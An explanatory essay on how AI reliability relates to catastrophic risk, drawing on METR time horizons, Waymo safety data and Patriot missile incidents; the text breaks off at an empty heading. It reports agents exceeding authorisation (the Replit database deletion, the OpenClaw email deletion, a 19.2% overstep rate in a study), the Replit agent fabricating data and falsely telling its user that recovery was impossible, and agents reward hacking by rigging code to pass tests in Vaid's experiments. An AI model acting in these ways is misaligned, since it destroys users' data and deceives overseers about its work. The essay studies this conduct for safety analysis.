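# Does making AI systems more reliable reduce or increase catastrophic risk?

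## What does it mean for an AI system to be reliable, and how does reliability enter into risk?

The reliability of an AI system is how consistently, robustly and predictably it does its task, and how mild its failures are. Companies that sell AI have reasons to want more reliable systems. People who study catastrophic risk, the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or lasting loss of human control, disagree about whether greater reliability reduces that risk. Some consider work on reliability to be safety work, others consider it another way of making AI powerful, and others think the answer depends on which kind of reliability improves.

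Whether reliability reduces risk depends partly on how much more work people give a more reliable system. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions over many steps, rather than only answering questions. An agent that errs once in a thousand tasks is safer per task than one that errs once in a hundred, but its owner may well give it far more to do. At 1,000 tasks a month, the less reliable agent makes about ten errors and the more reliable one makes about one. If that record leads the owner to give the more reliable agent 20,000 tasks a month, it makes about twenty errors.

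### Reliability and capability

Capability is what a system can do at all, and evaluators usually measure it as an average success rate on a set of tasks. Another popular measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human would take. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the evaluation group METR explains that a "2-hour task" is one that a new hire or freelance contractor with little or no prior context could finish in two hours. On tasks at its 50% horizon, a model fails about half the time. Few people would leave such a model to work unattended, though its performance may be impressive in a laboratory.

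*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) distinguishes a model's ability to succeed on a single attempt (capability) from its ability to keep succeeding on repeated attempts (reliability). Engineers have an older and stricter definition of reliability: the probability that a system will do its job without failing for a set length of time, within a stated range of conditions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) explains why this stricter definition is hard to apply to agents. The definition assumes that everyone knows what counts as a failure, what demands the system will meet and what the limits of the guarantee are. But an agent may reach the right result by an unsafe route, it will encounter web pages, tools and instructions that nobody listed in advance, and the software around it keeps changing.

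Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a reliability claim is meaningful only if it defines failure, states the range of operating conditions and is backed by documented evidence. That evidence may no longer apply whenever someone changes the model, the prompt or the tools.

### Four dimensions

Rabanser and colleagues take a more pragmatic approach. They surveyed aviation, nuclear power, car manufacturing and other fields where failures can kill people, found the same four concerns under different names, and developed twelve measurements based on them.

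Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way when someone runs it again under identical conditions. For outcomes, the score on a task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of repeated runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds on half its runs scores 0. Constant failure scores high because users can plan around it. If an agent fails on the same 40% of tasks every time, its user can learn which ones they are and stop assigning them to it. If it has a 60% chance of success on every task, the user can't predict which ones it will fail.

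Robustness means maintaining performance when inputs, tools or surroundings change, or when someone tries to cause a failure. Rabanser and colleagues measure only robustness to changes that aren't deliberate attacks. They make tools fail, change the format of the data and reword the instructions, then divide the agent's accuracy under these conditions by its normal accuracy. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) also includes deliberate attacks. This wider definition is more useful for catastrophic risk, because someone who wants an AI system to do serious damage will look for inputs that make it misbehave.

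An agent is predictable if people can tell when it is likely to fail. This depends partly on calibration, a match between stated confidence and actual success, so that answers given at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. But an agent that is right 70% of the time and assigns 70% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, and its confidence scores don't help users decide which answers to check. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also measure discrimination, which is whether the agent assigns higher confidence to its successes than to its failures.

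Hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact, are harmful because readers can't tell from the wording that they are false. Rabanser and colleagues describe one case in which Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. He bought a full-fare ticket to a family funeral, the airline refused the refund, and a Canadian tribunal ordered it to pay damages.

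The remaining dimension is bounded severity, which concerns how bad the agent's failures are when they happen. Rabanser and colleagues call this "safety". They multiply the probability that the agent breaks one of its operating rules by the average severity of a violation, then subtract the result from 1. They keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and catastrophically the other 1% would look fine in an average.

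Rabanser and colleagues put value alignment outside their scope, and they warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and calibrated while pursuing goals that conflict with what its user intends. An AI system that pursues goals its developers or users did not intend is usually called misaligned, and a high reliability score is no evidence against misalignment.

Safety engineers make the broader complaint that reliability and safety are different properties and sometimes conflict. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) makes this argument using the loss of the spacecraft Mars Polar Lander. When the lander's legs unfolded during the descent, they gave off spurious signals. The engineers of the onboard software had been told that such signals indicated a touchdown, so the software shut off the engines. The spacecraft crashed even though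 the legs and the software had both worked.

Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, uses two examples to distinguish reliability from safety in AI. Facial recognition can work perfectly while people use it to persecute a minority. Weather models make wrong predictions, yet aviation uses them safely because pilots get fresh measurements in flight and train for sudden changes. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that AI safety work relies too heavily on technical fixes, including reliability improvements, and gives too little attention to the larger system of people and machines.

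### Counting successes

How good is an agent that succeeds 80% of the time? That depends on whether one success is enough. Evaluators use two counts with confusingly similar names: pass@*k* is the chance of at least one success in *k* tries, and pass^*k* is the chance that all *k* tries succeed. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* and pass^*k* = *p*^*k*.

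A system that succeeds on 80% of tries has a 99.8% chance of succeeding at least once in four tries (pass@4) and a 41% chance of succeeding all four times (pass^4). Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, recommends pass@*k* for tools that need only one good solution and pass^*k* for agents that have to work every time, such as those that deal with customers.

Raising an agent's success rate per try from 80% to 95% barely changes pass@4, the chance that at least one of four tries succeeds, because it was already almost 100%. But it doubles pass^4, the chance that all four succeed, from 41% to 81%. The improvement therefore greatly helps people who want to leave the agent unsupervised, while those who can try repeatedly and recognise a good result, whether programmers or criminals, gain little except time.

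Khanal and colleagues tested the formulas' assumption that tries are independent and found that it fails systematically. They also cite an older result for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on simulated customer-service tasks in retail. It succeeded on 61% of single tries and on all eight of eight tries 25% of the time. If the tries were independent, the second figure would be only 2%. The likely reason for the gap is that 61% is an average over easy tasks, which the model almost always got right, and hard ones, which it almost always got wrong. Pan and colleagues warn against multiplying failure rates across agents, citing experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. If two agents each miss 1% of dangerous errors, they may therefore both miss the same error more often than once in 10,000 times.

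For very high success rates, percentages become hard to read, and engineers count nines instead. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, give the formula: a success probability *p* has *k* nines of reliability, where

*k* = −log₁₀(1 − *p*).

An accuracy of 90% is one nine, 99% is two, and 99.99% is four. Each additional nine means a tenth as many failures. In *New Paper*, a plain-language essay on their research, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that autonomous agents in high-stakes settings need three to five nines of accuracy before the unpredictability of their remaining failures stops mattering. They expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

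For most technology, people can reasonably stop adding nines of reliability at some point. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that this isn't so for existential risk, the permanent and worldwide extreme of catastrophic risk, because humanity could not recover from even one such failure. They use a deliberately simple model in which catastrophe strikes at random at a constant average rate. One more nine then makes permanent failure a tenth as likely, and civilisation lasts ten times as long on average. This result assumes that the number of occasions for failure stays the same. If every extra nine led people to run ten times as many dangerous operations, the expected time until catastrophe would not change.

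### From failure rate to harm

Risk analysts have long kept the danger of a thing apart from people's contact with it. Hendrycks and Mazeika write the relation as

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability,

where "hazard" covers how common and how severe a source of danger is, and the multiplication sign only indicates that the factors interact. A chemical plant can use less dangerous chemicals (hazard), sit far from any town (exposure) and give its workers protective clothing (vulnerability). In an extended version they divide by the ability to cope with an accident or recover from it, which they say may be zero if people lose control of a strong AI system.

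For failures of AI agents the equation can become a rule with quantities that one could, in principle, count:

harm = tasks delegated × failure rate × share of failures not caught × severity.

Delegation here means giving an AI system authority to act without a person approving each step. The number of tasks delegated represents exposure, and the failure rate and severity together make up the hazard. Severity is the average harm done by a failure that isn't caught. The share of failures not caught is a form of vulnerability. It is low when someone competent reviews the agent's work before it takes effect, and close to 100% when the work takes effect without review.

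In a hypothetical example, a developer cuts an agent's failure rate from 1% to 0.1%. Its users respond by delegating five times as many tasks. Because they now seldom see a mistake, they also miss half of the failures, up from a tenth.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks delegated | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Failure rate | 1% | 0.1% |
| Failures | 10 | 5 |
| Share not caught | 10% | 50% |
| Failures that get through | 1 | 2.5 |

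If the severity of failures stays the same, harm rises 2.5 times, even though the agent is ten times more reliable and the total number of failures has halved. Harm rises because users both delegate more and check less; either change alone would have left harm at half its original level. A tenfold cut in the failure rate is outweighed only when the growth in tasks, multiplied by the growth in the share of failures not caught, exceeds ten. Here the product is twenty-five.

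Harm per task fell by half. If people used to do the extra 4,000 tasks themselves and made more mistakes than the agent does, the change may have prevented more harm than it caused. The reduction matters much less if nobody would have attempted the new tasks without the agent, or if a single failure could be irreversible.

Much of the argument over reliability and catastrophe is about how the other terms change when the failure rate falls. The number of tasks may grow because a more reliable system can do more, because people trust it more, or through risk compensation, in which people use a system more dangerously because it has become safer. The share of failures not caught depends on automation complacency, in which people check an automated system less carefully because it usually works. Figures for these effects are scarce. Pan and colleagues point out that records of AI failures rarely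 include exposure, such as hours of work or numbers of tool calls, and without it a failure rate can't be calculated from a count of incidents.

The weakest assumption in the example is that failures stay equally severe. More reliable agents may get more consequential work, so that each remaining failure does more harm. Average failure rates also hide differences in severity. Pan and colleagues note that most agent failures are benign while a few are catastrophic. A developer could therefore achieve the tenfold improvement entirely by eliminating misnamed files and botched date formats, without changing catastrophic risk.

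The multiplication leaves out two further effects. First, reliability work may speed up the development of more dangerous AI by making current AI more useful. This is a question of differential progress, which means advancing safety-improving technology faster than the technology that creates the danger. Second, the rule treats a failure as something that goes wrong while the agent is doing what people wanted. If an agent is misaligned, meaning it has the wrong goals, its mistakes might expose or stop it, so fewer mistakes could mean more harm.

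## What disasters could more reliable AI prevent?

One reason to treat reliability work as safety work is that it could prevent harm that nobody intended. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building a web app on Replit, a platform whose AI agent writes and runs code for its users. Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*, reported that the agent deleted his live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. By Lemkin's account in SFist (2025), the agent then fabricated reports and user data and told him that recovery was impossible. But Replit's documentation described a way to roll back an app along with its database, as The Stack pointed out, and Replit did recover the data, according to a blog post, *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. The agent's false claim that recovery was impossible could have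 made the loss permanent, because a user who believes his data is gone has no reason to try restoring it.

In February 2026, an AI agent called OpenClaw deleted hundreds of emails belonging to Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment. She tried repeatedly to stop it remotely and finally had to intervene in person, according to the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026). In her explanation, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, she said she had told the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. This had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the agent had to condense the earlier part of its conversation to make room, and in doing so it lost her instruction to wait. This was a failure of robustness, because the agent stopped following a rule when the inbox was larger.

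Two incidents can't show how common such behaviour is. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) set out to measure it. They collected 44 real cases in which an agent did more than its user had authorised. For each case, they recorded the user's instruction, the criteria for finishing the job and the actions that would overstep. In one, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult an online forum, and the agent oversteps if it posts there from the user's account. They expanded these cases into 286 tasks by varying the setting, the stakes and the pressure on the agent.

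They ran these tasks in a simulated work environment where an agent could always finish the job without overstepping, but nothing blocked it from doing so. They tested four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools), over 6,864 runs. The agents overstepped in 19.2% of runs, with rates ranging from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the combination of model, effort and harness.

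The study's tasks come from cases where agents had already gone wrong, and they pressure the agent to do so again, so these figures don't estimate how often agents overstep in everyday use. The comparisons within the study are more informative. Agents overstepped just as often in runs where they finished the job (19.1%) as in runs overall, and the combinations that finished more jobs overstepped no less often. More reasoning made no difference overall. Ordinary pressures led to more overstepping (23.5%) than malicious instructions planted in the environment (17.6%). Agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs where doing so would cause direct harm and in 20.8% of comparable runs where it would be harmless, a gap that may be due to chance.

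On this evidence, an agent that completed more of its tasks might well have deleted Yue's email too. Following instructions more closely would have saved the email, and that also counts as reliability in Rabanser and colleagues' broad sense.

### How an error could become a catastrophe

Errors like the ones that lost emails could cause a catastrophe only if they happened where the stakes were far higher, or in a great many places at once.

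A weapon system's error has already contributed to the deaths of friendly forces. On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission and killed both of its crew. According to *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013), as the aircraft descended towards its base in Kuwait, the Patriot system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The system sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The Patriot crew fired in what they took to be self-defence. Eleven days later a Patriot battery destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, as FlightGlobal recounts.

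The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, nevertheless concluded that the Patriot battalions had "operated reliably". They engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and almost certainly stopped every one. But coalition aircraft also made about 41,000 flights in airspace monitored by 60 Patriot units. The board estimated that this created millions of opportunities for a mistake, so even very improbable failures could occur and kill people.

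The same problem affects any alarm that looks for something rare. Suppose that *m* real attacks occur among *N* harmless events, and that the system catches every attack but also raises a false alarm on a fraction *f* of the harmless events. Then

share of alarms that are false = *fN* / (*fN* + *m*).

With 41,000 flights and nine missiles, a system that mistakes one flight in 10,000 for a missile produces about four false alarms, nearly a third of all its alarms. At one in 100,000, false alarms fall to about 4% of the total. The real batteries fired at nine missiles and two friendly aircraft, so almost one in five of their targets was friendly.

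An error rate that sounds excellent may still be far too high, which is a strong argument for reliability. Early warning of nuclear attack is the extreme case. Every alarm has been false, because no such attack has happened since warning systems came into use. Someone would still have to believe a false alarm and decide to launch, unless a government has given that decision to a machine.

In power, water and other essential services, the danger from unreliable AI is mostly still to come. Carchidi (2026), in *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, observes that organisations have tended to use language models where failures do little harm. He also gives a small example of how AI and failing infrastructure can interact. When a power cut knocked out traffic signals in San Francisco in December 2025, a number of Waymo's driverless cars stopped in the streets with their hazard lights on.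 So many needed help at once that the remote staff apparently couldn't cope, and Waymo halted its service for the day. Because the cars run the same software, a situation that one can't handle is likely to stop others too, and a support team big enough for scattered failures may be much too small when many cars fail at once.

Popular AI models run as very large numbers of identical copies. Suppose a million copies each have a one-in-a-million chance per day of making a dangerous error. If they err independently, about one copy errs each day, and people can deal with each error as it happens. If all the copies err together or not at all, nothing happens for centuries and then a million errors happen at once. Both cases average one error a day, so measuring the failure rate can't distinguish them, but only the simultaneous errors could plausibly bring down a country's power grid.

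Shared flaws also weaken backups. Pan and colleagues' warning that agents built on the same model tend to fail together can be put into a simple engineering formula. Let each of two agents miss a dangerous error with probability *p*, and let *β* be the share of misses that have a cause common to both. The probability that both miss it is then about

*βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)².

If *p* is 1% and *β* is 10%, both agents miss the error about once in 925 times, rather than once in 10,000 if they were independent. Making each agent ten times more reliable would then make joint misses only about ten times rarer, compared with a hundred times rarer for independent agents. Lowering *β* by adding a check that works differently could help as much as a better model.

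### Waymo's record

Car crashes provide the best measurements of what a more reliable machine can do, because they are common, while catastrophes are too rare for anyone to count how many reliability has prevented. Waymo reports that its cars had travelled 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for average human drivers in the same areas. Over the whole distance, that means about 180 crashes instead of just over 1,000, a reduction of 82%. There were also 55 fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, a reduction of 95%.

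It is hard to compare Waymo's cars fairly with human drivers. Waymo adjusts the human crash rates to match the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and it leaves out freeways. It also raises the human rate on the assumption that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that last adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be roughly 74%.

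Outside researchers reached similar results. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people typically report to the police (*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). The institute also found 81% fewer injury crashes, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026).

The benefit varies with the type of crash. Waymo counts 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 it would expect from human drivers. Rear-end collisions were lower by only about half, at 88 compared with an expected 169. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault, and a self-driving car can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

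*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that in November 2026 three of the company's robotaxis drove into a construction closure on US Route 101, and another tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred its driverless cars from freeways. Similar incidents in May had led to an earlier restriction, and Waymo's corrections had evidently not solved the problem. Waymo paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets, though it says the recent incidents caused no collisions or injuries. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Carscoops, 2026) reported two recalls later that month, one of which still had no fix.

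The 82% figure still holds, because it compares driving on surface streets. But a regulator can't use it to predict how the cars will behave at a freeway construction site. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that even the record on city streets is hard to interpret, since Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles. He thinks robotaxis will have to be "magnitudes safer" than human drivers to expand.

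California's regulators could see the cars repeat the same mistake in public before it hurt anyone, and they could order the cars off the freeway. People trying to prevent a catastrophe may not have these advantages.

### Reliable parts in unsafe systems

Some safety researchers doubt that more reliable parts make a system safer. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that in some systems, parts interact in ways nobody can foresee, and each step sets off the next too quickly for people to intervene. In such systems, small failures will eventually combine into a large one. Extra safety devices can even add to the danger, because they give the parts more ways to interact.

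Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who co-wrote the analysis of Mars Polar Lander, is more hopeful than Perrow. She thinks engineers can prevent such accidents by designing constraints on how the parts interact. McCarthy, whose thesis she supervised, writes that Leveson considers high reliability "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety".

The Tornado's loss gives her argument considerable support. US Central Command found that the Patriot crew had followed procedures and the rules of engagement, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The Defense Science Board criticised the way the whole system was operated. Crews used a largely automatic mode, suited to heavy missile attacks, in a sky full of friendly aircraft. The army had trained them to trust the software, and batteries had poor links to other radars that might have corrected it. Making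 the Patriot break down less often would not have fixed any of these problems.

But Central Command did blame a failed part, the Tornado's transponder, which should have answered the Patriot's query. The board said the identification system in general had performed "very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. A working transponder might well have saved the crew.

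*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides more direct evidence on the objection. Vaid gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the tests that checked their code was faulty, so correct code failed it. An agent could be honest and either submit correct code anyway or report the fault, or it could cheat by writing code rigged to pass, which the instructions forbade. Researchers call this kind of cheating reward hacking. Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time.

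Vaid then put agents into teams with a shared file that listed their teammates' code and whether the checker had accepted it. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The model itself hadn't changed, so an evaluator who tested it outside a team would have badly underestimated how often it would cheat, as Leveson's argument predicts.

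An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, making it more than 99% reliable, but it didn't stop cheating from spreading. The rejected code stayed in the shared file, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw it went on to cheat. The reviewer might have caught most of those cheats too, in which case the finished software would have been sounder than the agents' behaviour.

Agents can fail together by copying each other as well as by having the same flaw from the start. Vaid built networks of 256 agents, planted one persistent cheater in each, and let every agent see the code of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents slowed the spread, so 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds instead of 30%. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes something similar among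 agents that wrote mathematical proofs, where a shared library automatically stored fraudulent proofs that the checker had accepted.

The choice of model also mattered a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, reported the faulty test in all 84 runs in which it saw an accepted cheat. A team of such agents would probably have stayed honest without any redesign. Evaluators would miss this form of robustness if they only tested agents individually. It may not carry over to other settings. Vaid cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

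Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. If that test had worked, correct code would have passed and the agents would have had little reason to cheat.

Component failures still cause many accidents, even if fixing them can't guarantee safety. Waymo replaced one component of city traffic, the driver, without changing the roads or anyone else on them. It also added remote staff and chose where its cars would operate, so the software doesn't account for the whole 82% reduction. But a reduction that large is hard to reconcile with another claim on McCarthy's list of Leveson's principles, that more reliable software will have "only minimal impact on safety". The claim is easier to defend if "reliable" means only that software meets its specification, because a car could follow a bad specification perfectly and still crash.

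### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation takes both component failures and their interactions seriously. Its best-known target is that any failure condition capable of causing a catastrophe should occur less than once per billion flight hours, or once in about 114,000 years of continuous flying. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains the derivation. Failures of aircraft systems had been causing about four accidents per 10 million flight hours, and the aim was to get below one. On the assumption that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, the allowance for each is

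10⁻⁷ per hour ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour.

AI agents fall far short of this. Rates per task and per hour aren't strictly comparable, but an agent that oversteps in 19.2% of test tasks hasn't reached even one nine, or 90%. Carchidi quotes a US National Academies report that calls the gap between 95% and ten nines "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone". He would combine language models with older, rule-based programs that can guarantee correct answers within a narrow domain.

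It would also be hard for a developer to prove that an AI system had met aviation's limit of one failure per billion hours. If a system runs for *n* hours without a failure, statisticians can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*, so proving that it met the limit would take about three billion hours without a failure. Waymo's cars have driven for about 14 million hours, assuming an average speed of 20 miles per hour. Even if they had never failed, that would show only that their failure rate was below about two per 10 million hours, some 200 times aviation's limit.

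Aircraft engineers rely heavily on design and analysis. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), ties the acceptable probability of a failure to its severity, refers to a rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, and has engineers consider common causes. If two control channels each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. If 1% of their failures have a shared cause, they will fail together about once in ten million hours, which is a hundred times the acceptable rate of once in a billion. Two copies of one language model may well share far more than 1% of their failures, so they would be a poor choice for channels meant to back each other up.

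As a different kind of backup, Yue's email software could have refused every deletion until she approved it. The agent could then have forgotten her instruction without losing any messages. Zhang and colleagues deliberately left such blocks out of their tests, so their 19.2% figure is how often agents under pressure would have needed one.

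## Is more reliable AI simply more capable AI?

Cutting an agent's failure rate prevents accidents, but it also lets the agent finish longer jobs. Suppose that a job takes *n* steps, that the agent gets each step wrong with probability *f* regardless of how the other steps went, and that one wrong step ruins the job. The agent then succeeds with probability

(1 − *f*)^*n*.

An AI agent with a failure rate of 1% per step finishes a 100-step job 37% of the time. At 0.1%, it finishes 90% of the time. The length of job it completes half the time grows from about 69 steps to 693. Someone who looked only at the finished jobs would conclude the agent had become far more capable, although it can't do any step it couldn't do before.

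Real agents sometimes notice a mistake and fix it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) models this with errors that first "contaminate" a job and can later ruin it. In one illustration, the agent makes an error on 3% of steps, and each further step with the error uncorrected has a 5% chance of making the job unrecoverable. If the agent also had, say, a 45% chance per step of repairing the error, only about one error in ten would ruin the job, since 5 ÷ (5 + 45) = 0.1. Teaching an agent to catch and fix its mistakes could therefore lengthen the jobs it can do about as much as cutting its error rate by a factor of ten.

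*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how agents fail, reports that METR similarly attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to better reliability and error recovery, rather than to raw reasoning or skill with tools alone. So much of what people call growing capability is growing reliability, but this doesn't mean that every kind of reliability grows with capability.

### From half the time to 99%

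The philosopher Toby Ord turned the step arithmetic into a model of METR's data. In *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), he proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, where the minutes are those a human would need. Statisticians call this chance the hazard rate. If it is constant, success falls with task length in the way a radioactive sample decays, and the agent's 50% horizon is its half-life. For a task of length *t* and a 50% horizon of *T*,

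success rate = 2^(−*t*/*T*).

An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's.

If a developer halves the hazard rate, every horizon doubles, whether the required success rate is 50%, 80% or 99%. Conversely, Ord points out, only a uniform cut in the hazard rate can lengthen all the horizons by the same factor. METR had found that the 50% horizon was doubling every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213. To that extent, the capability gains on METR's chart were the same thing as falling failure rates. This conclusion doesn't depend on the hazard rate being constant, an assumption Ord soon dropped.

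He did so in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data. Hamilton used the Weibull distribution, which adds a "shape" parameter *k*:

success rate = 2^(−(*t*/*T*)^*k*).

When *k* is 1, this is Ord's original model. When *k* is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on, so an agent that has survived the first hour is less likely to fail in the second. Hamilton found that *k* was below 1 for every AI model, with values clustered around 0.6. An agent with a *k* of 0.6 does better on very long tasks than Ord first thought. At twice its 50% horizon, it succeeds 35% of the time instead of 25%. But it does worse on short tasks, where people might hope for near-perfect reliability.

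The difference is large for today's models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update, reported 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Rearranging the formula gives the horizon at any other success rate *p*:

*T*ₚ = *T* × (log₂(1/*p*))^(1/*k*).

| Success rate required | Constant hazard (*k* = 1) | Falling hazard (*k* = 0.6) |
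|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.1 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 84 seconds |
| 99.9% | 2.3 minutes | 2 seconds |

Under either assumption, a model that succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person more than a day succeeds 99% of the time only on tasks that take a person less than a morning, and possibly only a few moments.

The right-hand column is only a rough guide. Two seconds is too short for a meaningful task, and Hamilton fitted the Weibull shape parameter to earlier models on an older set of problems. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives Hamilton's range for the best models as 0.6 to 0.9, and a shape of 0.9 would put the 99% horizon at about 15 minutes. Hamilton also found that the log-logistic, the type of curve METR uses, fits the data slightly better than the Weibull. Ord says the log-logistic gives 99% horizons 20 times longer,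 which would turn 84 seconds into 28 minutes. He calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain" for this reason.

More testing at ordinary task lengths won't settle the question. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it reports no 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and because a few broken tasks would distort the result. If 1% of the tasks in a test are impossible, even a perfect agent can score at most 99%. The 50% horizon is also imprecise. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), finds that a plausible systematic error in the human timings would shift METR's horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but hardly change the doubling time.

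There is another reason not to make much of the gap between 23 minutes and 84 seconds. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with human time. They found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as difficult for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. The two estimates lie near the ends of this flat stretch, so a slight improvement in a model could move its estimate from 84 seconds to 23 minutes, which would look like a huge gain in high-reliability work.

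If all the horizons keep rising together, ordinary progress will make models reliable at any given task some time after they can first do it. METR now estimates that its 50% horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that pace, the 99% horizon would reach 27 hours in about 22 months if the hazard is constant, or in about three years if the shape parameter is 0.6. METR expects a similar trend at higher success rates, but it infers this from the 50% and 80% horizons, and a model's last 1% of failures could have different causes from the rest.

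### Inability and inconsistency

METR's time horizon does not distinguish an agent that always solves the same half of the tasks from one that solves every task half the time, although the first can't do the remaining tasks and the second can do them all, but inconsistently.

METR's data fall in between. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had consistently solved every task it sometimes solved, its success rate on these tasks would have risen from roughly 50% to 67%, closing about a third of the gap to 100%. Closing the rest would have required new abilities.

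Repeated runs often agree in METR's results. Zhao reports that Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Zhao also cites an analysis of the horizon at which an agent succeeds on all of four tries. Under Ord's first model, which treats all tasks of a given length as equally hard, this horizon would be a quarter of the ordinary one, because doing a task four times is like doing a task four times as long. On average across AI models, it was shorter by a factor of only 2.3 to 2.4.

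These differences between tasks can also make the overall failure rate fall over time without the agent getting safer within any task. If an agent attempts 100 tasks, 50 of which it never fails and 50 of which have a 50% chance of failure every hour, 25 of the 100 tasks will fail in the first hour and 12 or 13 of the remaining 75 in the second. The failure rate drops from 25% to 17% because half of the hard tasks have already failed, but the risk in each remaining task is unchanged. Zhao proves that a falling curve like Hamilton's is compatible with a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises within each task.

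Other experiments suggest that the hazard rises during a run. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) finds that it accelerates, and advises companies to assume that long jobs will go worse than the step formula predicts. Khanal and colleagues found something similar with the open model Qwen3 30B. It succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks, so the formula predicts a success rate of 0.758⁴, or 33%, on tasks about four times as long, but the actual rate was 22%. The researchers suspect that an agent that has formed a wrong idea tends to stick with it.

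A long task may also be harder from the start. In four preregistered experiments with two open models, Zhao gave the models the same opening steps in a shorter and a longer version of a task. Accuracy on those shared steps was lower in the longer version every time. The biggest single cause seems to have been that the models had to look things up in longer lists of data in the longer version. Making an agent reliable on one-hour tasks may therefore not make it equally reliable on a day's work, even if that work is a chain of one-hour tasks.

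### What two years of better models changed

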